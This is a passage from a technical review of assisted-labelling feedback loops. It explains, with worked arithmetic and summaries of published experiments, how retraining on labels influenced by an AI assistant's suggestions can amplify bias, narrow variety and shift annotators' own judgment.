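Amin and colleagues consider single decisions, not retraining. The problem is worse in a labelling loop because the assistant learned from earlier annotators' labels, so its agreement with the current annotators partly reflects their own opinions.

Let H be the human log-odds without a suggestion and L the assistant's. If annotators add k times the assistant's log-odds to their own, and the next model learns the resulting preferences exactly, then

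L(next) = H + k × L.

Hardt shows that retraining follows this rule when labels respond to the model in this way and training uses the standard loss for yes-or-no labels. Suppose 73% of unaided annotators prefer B, the secure file-path function, so H is 1. With k below 1, the log-odds settle at H/(1 − k) wherever the assistant starts. The 73% preference becomes 88% when k = 0.5 (log-odds of 2) and 99.3% when k = 0.8 (log-odds of 5).

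The model ends up preferring the same answer as most annotators, but far too strongly. A test that only checks which answer the model prefers would not detect the problem. This fits Hardt's conclusion that repeated retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not their absolute values. At k = 1 there is no fixed point, and the log-odds rise by 1 every round, so the model approaches certainty that B is better.

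When k is above 1, the outcome depends on where the model starts. For k = 1.5, the tipping point is at log-odds of −2, where the model gives B a 12% chance of being better. A model that starts at −1 moves to −0.5, then 0.25, then 1.4, and continues towards certainty that B is better. A model that starts at −3 moves to −3.5, then −4.25, then −5.4, where it gives B a chance of about 0.5%. The annotators are the same in both cases, and most of them would choose B if they worked alone. If 88% of them preferred B unaided, the tipping point would be −4, and the model that starts at −3 would move towards B instead.

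A small share of unassisted labels can remove the trap. Suppose 5% of labels are unassisted in every round, with k still at 1.5 and H at 1. The model that starts at −3 moves slowly back, favours B after nine rounds, and settles at nearly 99% for B. With only 2% unassisted, it stays trapped at about 2.6%. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) proves a related result for two generative models that learn from each other's output. If the share of real data is above some threshold and the models meet certain technical conditions, there is only one stable point, and retraining leads to it from any starting point.

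Training that discourages extreme predictions can have the same effect. Hardt shows that, for models that predict a number, penalizing large predictions can keep even very strong feedback under control. In the log-odds example, if training halved the log-odds each round, k would effectively fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and the model would settle at 88% for B from any starting point.

It is unclear how often k exceeds 1 in practice. It could happen, for example, if the screen shows only a verdict, such as "B is better", when the model is only 55% sure, and annotators treat it as a confident opinion. The earlier experiment with randomly assigned verdicts could help measure this if it also varied the assistant's confidence.

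### Conditions for settling on the model's judgment

Reusing assisted labels does not in itself entrench errors. If annotators average, the initial error disappears at any reliance short of complete copying, and learner bias is what keeps the model away from the human judgment. For right-or-wrong labels, the balance between catching and spoiling sets the final error rate. If annotators add the suggestion to their own view, the outcome depends on whether k is above or below 1. The loop converges on a judgment that comes from the model, not from the annotators, under any of these conditions:

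- Annotators copy every suggestion and there are no unassisted labels, or the human share of the labels shrinks so fast that its sum over all rounds is finite.
- Training adds an error in the same direction each time. The final deviation is then b/(1 − w), which is small if w is low and many times larger than b if w is close to 1.
- Annotators never correct a certain class of errors, and no unassisted labels correct them either.
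- Annotators give the assistant's log-odds more than full weight (k above 1), the first assistant is on the wrong side of the tipping point, and there are too few unassisted labels to bring it back.

Avoiding all four only returns the labels to the human judgment, which may be wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a simple statistical model that retrains on its own output after a verifier, either a person or another model, has filtered it. Over many rounds, the retrained model converges on the verifier's best estimate, which is the truth only if the verifier is unbiased. Stricter filtering changes how fast the model converges but not the estimate it reaches. The proof assumes that the verifier's knowledge stays fixed, whereas an annotator who sees the assistant's suggestion may accept in one round what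 they would have rejected in the one before.

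## What theorems and retraining experiments show

Most published research on retraining does not include an annotator who sees the model's suggestions. Some papers mix labels from people with labels from a model, some let a checker reject the model's output but not change it, and some involve no people at all. The results are still relevant to the labelling loop because they include learner bias b and model weight w under other names.

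### Human and machine labels in one pool

Taori and Hashimoto proved their bound for a setting like photo tagging. Some people tag their photos by hand, others accept the tags a model proposes, and the developer later collects all the photos to train the next version. The first model learns from human labels only. In each later round, the developer adds m new human labels and k labels from the current model, then trains a new model on everything collected so far.

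In this setting, nobody corrects the model's labels, and human annotators don't see them. This setting matches assisted labelling only if annotators either copy a suggestion unchanged or ignore it, and copy at the same rate for every kind of item. In that case, 100 assisted labels with a reliance of 0.8 are equivalent to 80 model labels and 20 human ones.

Taori and Hashimoto track one statistic at a time, such as the share of people in cooking photos whom the model tags as women. They call a training method consistently calibrated if, for any set of training labels, this statistic in the trained model's output stays within a small distance δ of its value in those labels. So δ is an upper limit on the learner bias b.

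Suppose the labels in the pool deviate from the human ones by D. The next model then deviates by at most D + δ. Its k labels push the pool's deviation up and the m human labels pull it down, and the two balance when m × D = k × δ. The model's own deviation at that point is

D + δ = (k/m) × δ + δ = ((m + k)/m) × δ.

The model weight here is w = k/(m + k), so 1 − w is m/(m + k), and the bound equals δ/(1 − w). This is the fixed point b/(1 − w) of the averaging model with δ in place of b. The theorem also shows that the deviation stays within this limit in every round, provided δ doesn't grow with the pool. The limit is 2δ if half of the new labels come from the model and 5δ if 80% do.

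### Why picking the likeliest label amplifies

The size of δ depends on how a model turns its uncertainty into a label. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of pictures of women who work in healthcare. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which. A model that always picks the most likely label calls all of them nurses. If this model supplies half of the new labels, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%, and if it supplies 80%, the share rises to 93%. A model that samples instead, calling a random two-thirds nurses and the rest doctors, keeps the share at 67%.

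However, sampled labels are right for only 56% of these pictures (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), while the most likely label is right for 67%. A developer who tests only for accuracy would therefore choose the most likely label, even though that method causes amplification.

The same choice arises when an assistant judges pairs of answers. If 67% of annotators prefer answer B for a certain kind of prompt, the assistant will agree with them most often by always choosing B. Annotators who see that verdict don't learn that a third of their colleagues would disagree.

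Some image classifiers behave like samplers even though they always output their top label. Here Taori and Hashimoto rely on a conjecture by Nakkiran and Bansal called distributional generalization, which applies to classifiers that fit all their training examples perfectly, even the atypical ones. Roughly, such a classifier has memorized individual pictures of nurses and doctors and gives a new picture the label of the ones it resembles, so its labels come out in about the same proportions as the training labels.

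### Three retraining experiments

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on three tasks. For the first, they used images of animals and vehicles and adjusted the set so that half showed dogs. A classifier started with 50,000 correctly labelled images and received 5,000 new ones in each of 90 rounds. The share of images it labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the classifier had labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it had labelled half.

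The classifier's overall accuracy also rose, by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because its training set kept growing. The extra data also limited the bias. When the researchers trained each version on a random 50,000 images from the pool, the dog share rose further and came closer to the theoretical limit.

The second task was to describe what people in a photo are doing and who they are, using the imSitu dataset. In the activities that Taori and Hashimoto examined, 70% of the people in the human labels were women. The first model predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when 80% of new labels came from the model, and to 95% when half did. In activities where most of the people were men, the predictions shifted towards men.

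Most of this error arose before any feedback. Training on purely human labels added 20 points, and the loop added another 7 or 5. Checking the original labels would not have revealed the error, because it came from the training. The theorem sets no useful limit here, since 70% plus twice 20 points is more than 100%.

In the third task, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences from the web. It generated 80% of the new training text in each round. Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of generating text, nucleus sampling and beam search. Nucleus sampling draws each next word at random from the more probable ones. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, so it resembles picking the most likely label. The researchers counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive text.

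With nucleus sampling, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the predicted limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model only, and nothing guaranteed that later models would stay within it.

Feedback didn't make the text more toxic. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, compared with 23% of the original sentences. The first model's completions were already less toxic than its data, and beam search amplified that difference.

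If classifiers that fit their data perfectly behave like samplers, overfitting a language model should stabilize beam search. When Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 for five times as long in each round, the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. This supports the explanation, but overfitting is less useful as a remedy because the model became far worse at predicting new text, and 25% of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data, up from 11%.

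### Simulated users

Veprikov and colleagues simulated users whose responses to a model's predictions became part of its data. Users see a share p of the predictions, and each recorded response is the prediction plus random noise. The parameter s sets the amount of noise, and at s = 0 users copy the prediction exactly. The gap between predictions and data grew without limit with p = 1 and s = 3, but hardly changed with p = 0.1 and s = 0.9.

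These two parameters resemble reliance and the share of assisted labels, but the users have no opinions of their own. Their responses scatter evenly around the prediction, so they never pull the model towards a human judgment. Only the original outcomes, a share 1 − p of the data, can do that.

A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) more closely resembles the effect of a verdict. A platform's decision whether to recommend an item raises or lowers the probability of a positive recorded outcome, such as a click, by 20%. The platform's model starts out unbiased and retrains on the recorded outcomes. Its predictions eventually settle about 0.2 too high for one group of users and 0.2 too low for another. The model predicts the recorded outcomes well but misjudges users' interests.

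This error doesn't fade the way an initial error does under averaging, where the assistant's pull weakens as its judgment approaches the human one. A yes-or-no decision shifts the record by the same amount however confident the model is. A bare verdict such as "B is better" could have the same effect on annotators.

### A checker who can only accept or reject

In the filtering process that Yi and colleagues analysed, the verifier passes or rejects each item but, unlike an annotator who corrects labels, does not supply the right answer. The next model learns only from items that passed in the latest round.

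In their main model, each item has features x and a label y, and the task is to find the coefficients θ that relate them. The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, θc, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It accepts an item if

|y − xᵀθc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc.

The left side is the distance between the label and the verifier's prediction. On the right, r sets how far the verifier's tolerance extends around θc, and σc allows for random noise. A smaller r means a stricter verifier. The verifier's bias is the distance between θc and the true coefficients.

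Yi and colleagues also analyse the case of a single number, where the mechanism is easier to follow. Suppose a model proposes scores for a certain kind of answer. The right average is 60, and the model's proposals start with that average and a standard deviation of 10. The verifier accepts only scores from 60 to 80. Most of the rejected scores are low, so the accepted scores average 67.2, and the next model makes proposals around that value. The third column shows a more lenient verifier whose range has the same midpoint.

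| Round | Average if verifier accepts 60–80 | Average if verifier accepts 50–90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 67.2 | 62.8 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 64.7 |
| 3 | 69.8 | 66.0 |
| Limit | 70 | 70 |

The average stops moving only when the verifier rejects equally many proposals on both sides, which happens at the midpoint of its range. Yi and colleagues prove that the series always converges to this point by showing that each round is a contraction, meaning that any two models are closer together after filtering than before. How much the gap shrinks depends on how much of the proposals' variance remains after filtering. Near the midpoint, each round leaves 29% of the distance to it with the strict verifier and 77% with the lenient one.

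Random errors disturb this path unless the number of accepted items keeps growing. Without a verifier, retraining doesn't push the model in any particular direction, and random errors add up from round to round.

The verifier must reject values that are too low as well as those that are too high. Yi and colleagues prove that if it rejects only values above a limit, the average drifts downwards without end. By the same reasoning, annotators who rejected answers for being too short but never for being too long would make each new model wordier than the last.

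Filtering can still improve a model, because the verifier's knowledge reduces chance errors. If σ is the standard deviation, n₀ the number of original human scores and n₁ the number of accepted proposals, the expected squared error after one round is approximately

σ² × (m₁² + m₂²/n₀ + m₂/n₁).

Here m₁ is the shift that an off-centre filter causes, in standard deviations, and m₂ is the share of the variance that survives. The formula leaves out some small terms. Before filtering, the squared error is σ²/n₀. With 100 human scores and a standard deviation of 10, the first model is typically off by 1 point. If the verifier accepts scores from 50 to 70, a range centred on the right answer, one round with 800 accepted proposals reduces the typical error to 0.35 points. But if the range is off-centre by 1.3 points, the added bias cancels the gain.

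Over many rounds, only an unbiased verifier keeps improving the model. A slightly biased one helps at first, as chance errors shrink, but the gains then level off or partly reverse as its bias becomes the main source of error. A strongly biased verifier makes the model worse than it was at the start. The long-run result depends on whether the verifier's error is smaller than the original model's.

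Yi and colleagues also tested this on generated images and text. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten MNIST digits. In each round, a verifier, a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, kept the 10% of new images that looked most real. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of difference from real images, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without filtering, the generator deteriorated badly, and with weaker verifiers it stopped improving early or got worse.

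A second measure, of how well the model accounts for real test images, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. The verifier rewarded digits that looked sharp, so the generator kept getting better at those while it got worse elsewhere. The theory predicts this pattern for a biased verifier.

In the text experiment, a small language model summarized news articles from the XSUM dataset. In each round, a program kept the one-eighth of the model's summaries that shared the most words with human-written summaries, and the model retrained on those. Its test scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, they fluctuated around the starting value.

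Neither experiment used human verifiers, and the model could not influence the standard that either verifier applied. The text filter also had a human answer for every item. In a labelling loop, however, annotators may get part of their standard from the assistant, as when language models drafted the guidelines for the Skywork project. Suppose annotators would accept scores centred on 60 on their own, but a guideline drafted by the first assistant moves the centre to 64. Repeated retraining then moves the model towards 64 and settles there.

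This happens only if the influence lasts. If annotators are swayed only by what the current model proposes, so that the centre of their range always lies halfway between the model's average and their own standard of 60, the series still ends at 60. It gets there more slowly, because each round with the strict range leaves about 65% of the remaining distance instead of 29%.

### Self-labelling and discarded data

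Researchers had already found a version of the loop in pseudo-labelling, a form of self-training used in image classification. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed that a network trained this way fits its own incorrect labels, which they call confirmation bias. They reduced it by training on blends of two images and their labels, and by including a minimum number of human-labelled images in every small batch of training data. This minimum keeps w below 1 at every step.

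*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias is worse when there are fewer human labels, and that much of it may arise early in training. Better initial labels improved the final result. The averaging model predicts no such lasting effect for any w below 1, but when a network labels its own data, nobody corrects the mistakes it has already learned.

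Researchers studying model collapse later examined what happens if developers discard old data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues described an early stage, in which models trained on other models' output lose rare cases, and a late stage, in which the output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data were added to the original data rather than replacing them.

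In the simple case of estimating an average, keeping old labels limits how much error builds up. Let v be the variance of the chance error in one batch of labels. If each model learns only from the previous model's batch, every round adds v, and the total after ten rounds is 10v. If all batches stay in the pool, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data and adds v/100. The total, v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), then never exceeds (π²/6)v, or about 1.64v. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this number.

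Keeping old data is less effective against learner bias, because errors in the same direction don't average out. Suppose each round of training adds 2 points of deviation, and humans label only the first batch while the model labels the rest. If each batch replaces the last, the deviation is 20 points after ten rounds and 200 after a hundred. If all batches stay in the pool, it is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or 5.9 points, after ten rounds and 10.4 after a hundred. It still has no upper limit unless there is a steady supply of new human labels, as in Taori and Hashimoto's theorem.

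*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that mixing in real data generally doesn't remove the damage from synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. *Position* (2025) argues that this doesn't make collapse inevitable, because accumulating data keeps the error bounded even as the real share approaches zero. The two results are compatible, since a model can be permanently somewhat worse than one trained on real data without getting worse every round.

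### Experiments with real annotators

No experiment was found that ran the full loop with real annotators for more than two rounds and compared the result with a group that saw no suggestions. None was found for preference labels either. Some projects have run several rounds without such a comparison, including one that corrected a Latin parser over nine rounds. *LOST* (2019), which presents a tool for labelling images, describes another. Two annotators corrected the boxes that a model had drawn around objects, 150 images at a time, and the model was retrained after each batch. The project checked the annotators' boxes against existing reference labels, which makes it possible to see whether the labels get worse. But its purpose was to demonstrate the tool, and it can't show what the same annotators would have drawn unaided.

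*Panel Transitions for Genre Analysis in Visual Narratives* (2023) had annotators judge a model's labels for pairs of comic panels over several rounds of training. By the end, agreement between the model's predictions and the annotators' feedback was moderate. Since the annotators were responding to those predictions, the agreement could mean that the model had learned from the annotators or that its predictions had influenced their judgments.

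*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports the nearest thing to a controlled test. (The Beck of *Bias in the Loop* is a different person.) Twenty-one students labelled German tweets as supporting, opposing, merely mentioning or being unrelated to measures against the pandemic. Each student labelled 100 tweets in each of two rounds. One group of seven saw no suggestions. The second saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. The third saw the same model's suggestions in the first round, but in the second round each student had a personal model, which retrained after every ten tweets on the experts' labels and the student's own assisted labels.

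In the third group, each student's personal model was retrained on that student's own labels. After 40 labels, every personal model already differed from the original on at least ten suggestions. Yet the students did not become notably more likely to accept suggestions, accepting 68% in the first round and 69% in the second. The group with the unchanging model accepted 73% and 72%. Beck, Lee and colleagues conclude that updating the suggestions did not generally amplify bias, although the effect varied considerably between students.

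However, the experiment could hardly have produced much amplification, because each personal model learned from 200 expert labels and at most 70 assisted ones. Even if a student copied every suggestion, w was at most 70/270, or 0.26, which limits the final deviation to 1.35 times the learner bias. A stable acceptance rate is also hard to interpret, because students whose judgment had not declined might still accept more suggestions from a model that had learned their views.

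Students labelled 91% of a set of test tweets correctly with suggestions from the unchanging model, 83% with suggestions from the updated models, and 71% without suggestions. But the test tweets came from the 200 that the experts had labelled to train the model, so nearly all the suggestions for them were right. On expert-labelled tweets held back from its training, the model was right only 68% of the time.

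One student in the third group spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. The researchers removed this student's labels as faulty. That was reasonable for a study of label quality, but it excluded the only annotator whose reliance was close to 1, where the theory predicts the most amplification.

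## Annotators whose trust or judgment changes over the rounds

The models of repeated labelling described so far assume that annotators' reliance on the assistant and the labels they would give without it stay constant. In a project that lasts for months, both can change. Annotators may copy more suggestions as they come to trust the assistant, or fewer after they notice its mistakes. They may also start to judge as the assistant does, so that even their unassisted labels move towards its judgment.

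### When agreement earns trust

Annotators seldom find out whether a label was right, but they and their managers can see how closely the recorded labels match the assistant's suggestions. A close match can raise trust because it looks like evidence of accuracy, but it may only mean that annotators copied many of the suggestions. *Bias in the Loop* warns of a similar confusion in studies of pre-filled labels, which often measure quality by agreement between annotators even though the same suggestions may have influenced all of them.

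Take the earlier averaging example, in which annotators working alone give 60 points and the assistant gives 70. With reliance a, the average assisted label is (1 − a) × 10 points below the suggestion. Suppose also that annotators look at this gap after each round. If it is under 5 points, they trust the assistant more and a rises by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. If it is over 5 points, a falls by 0.1, down to a minimum of 0.2. (This rule is invented for illustration.)

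If the assistant never changes, the annotators' starting reliance determines the outcome. Annotators who start at 0.6 see a gap of 4 points, so they copy more, which shrinks the gap further. They end at 0.9, and their labels average 69. Annotators who start at 0.4 see a gap of 6 points and become more cautious. They end at 0.2, and their labels average 62.

Retraining can preserve this split. Suppose 80% of labels are assisted and each round of training adds 6 points of learner bias. The assistant's deviation from the annotators' own judgment then follows e(next) = 0.8a × e + 6.

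| Round | Reliance (cautious start) | Gap annotators see | Assistant's score | Reliance (trusting start) | Gap annotators see | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 70.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 69.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 68.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 67.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 73.7 |
| Final | 0.2 | 5.7 | 67.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 81.4 |

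When annotators start out cautious, the training labels end up averaging 61.1, close to the annotators' own judgment of 60. When they start out trusting, the labels average 75.4, closer to the assistant's 81.4. The assistant is then three times as far from the annotators' own judgment as it is after a cautious start, yet the gap they see is less than half as large.

A smaller learner bias can remove the better outcome. If training adds only 2 points a round, the gap soon falls below 5 points whatever the starting reliance. Reliance then climbs to 0.9, and the assistant settles 7.1 points too high. If reliance had stayed at 0.2, the assistant would have settled only 2.4 points too high.

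The trap arises because annotators compare the suggestions with labels that the suggestions influenced. If annotators compared the suggestions with unassisted labels, they would see the full deviation. With a learner bias of 6 points, that deviation never falls below 5 points, so reliance would drop to 0.2 from either starting value.

### Simulated clinicians

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital to simulate doctors' changing trust in a model that predicts which patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and the doctors believe it, they may replace treatment with palliative care, and the patient dies. This is performative prediction, because the prediction changes the outcome. But the simulation only changes labels, so it also fits annotators who accept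 a model's false alarms.

In this simulation, trust is the probability that a false alarm becomes the recorded label. Missed deaths don't change the labels, because a patient who would die despite treatment still dies, so the only errors that enter the labels are false alarms.

About 10% of the patients died. In the main experiments, the first model had a false positive rate of 20%, so it flagged 20% of the patients who would survive. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 die and the model wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. If clinicians trust it completely, 280 patients are labeled as deaths in the new data, and 180 of those labels are wrong.

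After each update, Adam and colleagues reset the model's threshold, the predicted risk above which it flags a patient, to keep the false positive rate at 20% on the recorded data. But the 180 false alarms are now recorded as deaths, so only 720 of the 900 survivors are still recorded as survivors. The model can flag 20% of those, or another 144 patients. If it has also learned to flag patients like the first 180, its real false positive rate is 324 out of 900, or 36%. After one more round, it is 49%. This arithmetic ignores older data, which would slow the increase.

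In the simulation, the false positive rate kept growing with the number of updates when annotators trusted the model completely. Keeping trust constant at a lower level, down to 0.5, slowed the growth. With the feedback loop present, a model never updated after 1997 did better than one retrained every year. Retraining on the latest year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to changes in hospital records.

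AUC, a common measure of model performance, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives. For a simple linear model, AUC stayed stable while the false positive rate rose, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order but flagged more of them.

Adam and colleagues also let trust vary, setting it to 1 minus the model's latest false positive rate, so a rate of 20% gives a trust of 0.8. They measured the rate on the original training data, which the model's predictions had not altered. More false positives should then reduce trust and limit the number of new false labels.

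This worked for an XGBoost model but not for a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose quickly as the researchers reset it on the growing pool of data. The higher threshold reduced false alarms on the original patients, so trust increased even as the model got worse on new ones. To keep trust in line with performance, the items therefore need to resemble those that annotators currently see, as well as have clean labels.

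Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, mostly assumed that every false alarm becomes a label, but in one comparison they tested two ways of halving the number of false labels at the first update. A model with a 20% false positive rate whose users rejected half of its false alarms at random degraded considerably less than a model with a 10% rate whose users accepted them all. Random rejections remove some of the model's most confident errors, whereas raising the threshold to lower the false positive rate removes only borderline ones. By the same reasoning, annotators who sometimes overrule a confident suggestion may protect the data better than a developer who hides the assistant's least confident suggestions.

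### People who learn the assistant's bias

All these simulations hold human judgment fixed. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether working with a biased model changes people's judgment. Fifty people first saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.08% of the time.

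The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. It labelled 65.33% of new sets "more sad", although again only half were. Training therefore added about 12 percentage points of learner bias.

The classifier amplified the bias more when the labels were noisier. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias without amplifying it. When they used random labels with the same 3-point bias, it called every set "more sad". The human labels, which were right 63% of the time, produced a result between these two. As with the pictures of nurses and doctors, a classifier that can't tell the cases apart gives the more common answer.

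Next, 50 new participants judged 150 sets alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 sets with the classifier. For each set they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched 32.72% of the time.

More importantly, the answers participants gave before seeing the classifier's also shifted toward its rate. Of these initial answers, 50.72% were "more sad" in the first of six blocks and 61.44% in the last, which is about three-quarters of the way from the participants' own baseline to the classifier's rate. Participants could not have been copying the classifier's answers, because they had not yet seen them.

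Participants who saw other people's answers rather than the classifier's showed no significant drift. Glickman and Sharot also misled two groups about the source of the answers. Those who saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person reached 55.28% in the last block, and those who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI system reached 54.6%. Both the answers and the belief that they came from AI therefore contributed to the drift.

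The drift was smaller in another task, where participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. After 30 trials with an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at the start. A follow-up with five blocks produced an average bias of 5 points. Participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although the measured influence was equal. The accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so a good assistant can improve unassisted labels.

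Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on the answers of people it had influenced, so they tested each step of the loop but not a second round. They also leave open how long the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found some evidence that it continues after the AI's help ends. In three experiments, participants sorted cases in a simulated medical diagnosis task with a biased assistant, then worked without it and repeated its errors. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people could do this task well alone, and the assistant's errors were noticeable.

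The effect may extend beyond volunteers in online experiments. The same paper describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decision-making changed after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria.

### Unassisted labels from experienced annotators

Hiding the assistant's suggestion on the next item doesn't restore the annotators' original judgment if they have already learned the assistant's. In the same example, the annotators start at 60 and the assistant at 70, with no learner bias. With a model weight of 0.8, the assistant closes 20% of the gap in each round. If the annotators' own judgment also moves 10% of the way towards the assistant's in each round, the two converge at 63.3, and no one could tell from the later labels that the annotators once preferred 60.

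With a learner bias of 2 points, the gap between the assistant's scores and the annotators' stabilises at 6.7 points, smaller than the 10 points it would reach if the annotators' judgment stayed fixed. But both scores keep rising by about 0.7 points a round until they reach the end of the scale. A developer who regularly collected unassisted labels from these annotators would see a steady, moderate gap and could easily conclude that the loop was under control.

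Drift also distorts measurements of reliance. Suppose people who have never used the assistant agree with it 40% of the time, and annotators who see its suggestions agree 82% of the time. Reliance, measured as the increase in agreement divided by the largest possible increase, is (0.82 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.7. If the comparison group has used the assistant before and now agrees with it 60% of the time unaided, reliance is (0.82 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.55. The assistant's influence appears weaker because the baseline already includes part of it.

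Asking annotators to commit to an answer before they see the model's suggestion does not stop their judgment from drifting over the rounds. Glickman and Sharot's participants did this on every set of faces, and their first answers still drifted. In 2022, Adam and colleagues proposed measuring a model's influence by recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. That would capture how the prediction changed the clinician's opinion of the current patient, but not how earlier predictions had already shifted the clinician's first opinion.

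*Bias in the Loop* cites research by Wu and colleagues in which people who returned to working alone after collaborating with AI were less motivated and more bored. Annotators' unassisted labels could likewise become less careful, as well as closer to the assistant's.

### When people push back

Annotators can also lose trust in the model. *Bias in the Loop* cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it performs better than humans overall. In the example with two outcomes, a few visible errors could lower reliance below the tipping point and keep the labels near the human judgment, but annotators would also reject more correct suggestions.

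It is less clear how much this happens in labelling work. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, early errors had no clear effect on later answers, and among the students who labelled German tweets, acceptance rates barely changed. But each person worked on ten tables in the first experiment and 200 tweets in the second, so neither experiment could detect changes that take months.

People may also resist only the most obvious bias. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, describe hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which participants followed a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. In a labelling loop, such resistance could limit how far the assistant drifts, but annotators might not notice a slowly growing bias for many rounds. The point at which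 they resist could also shift if their own sense of what is normal drifts with the assistant.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues claim that biases compound as people's AI-influenced decisions enter the next model's training data. They support this with studies that found stronger biases in newer models. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of human feedback, since developers change much else between models.

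## Loss of variety and drift toward the model's style

Many questions developers ask annotators have no single right answer. Whether a reply sounds too formal, or which of two good explanations is better, depends partly on the reader. On questions like these, an assisting model can make labels more alike without making any of them wrong, and the next model then learns a narrower range of judgments than people hold.

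### How a majority vote removes minority readings

Suppose annotators tag chatbot replies by tone. Working alone, each would tag a certain kind of reply "too formal" with probability 0.3. When the assistant suggests the tag, that probability rises to 0.6. As in the experiment with GPT-4's themes, five people label each reply and the dataset keeps a tag if at least three apply it. If they decide independently, each with probability p of applying the tag, the chance that it enters the dataset is

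10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Suppose 30% of annotators would apply a tag on their own, but 60% keep it when the model has already filled it in. If the final label is the majority vote of five independent annotators, the chance that the tag is recorded rises from 16% to 68%. The dataset doesn't show that 40% of annotators still disagree with the tag.

Minority readings also become rarer in the labels when the assistant sides with the majority. Suppose 30% of people prefer answer A for a certain kind of prompt, the assistant always recommends B, and reliance is 0.5.

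| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choices for A | 30% | 15% |
| Majority labels for A | 16% | 2.7% |
| Items on which all five annotators agree | 17% | 44% |
| Reward gap between B and A | 1.6 | 3.6 |

The last row is the score difference that a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn from the majority labels. From individual unassisted choices, it would learn a difference of 0.85. Voting roughly doubles that difference, and the suggestions more than double it again, but the developer sees only that unanimous agreement has risen from 17% to 44%.

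Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, cite Siththaranjan and colleagues' argument that pooling preference data favours the majority and ignores minority preferences. They also cite Poddar and colleagues, who trained reward models to distinguish between users with different preferences and outperformed existing methods by 10–25%. Such models need data that preserves those differences, so they can learn little if a developer keeps only the assisted majority labels.

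### Retraining on the outputs people pick

Variety can also disappear from a model's outputs when people choose their favourites and the developer trains on those. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four images for each request, and the user enlarges the one they like best. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model trains on the outputs people picked from the previous model.

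In their analysis, the current model produces K outputs independently, and a person picks output xₖ with probability

e^r(xₖ) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)),

where the reward r(x) measures how much people like output x. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model learns only from the picks and never sees the rewards or the rejected outputs.

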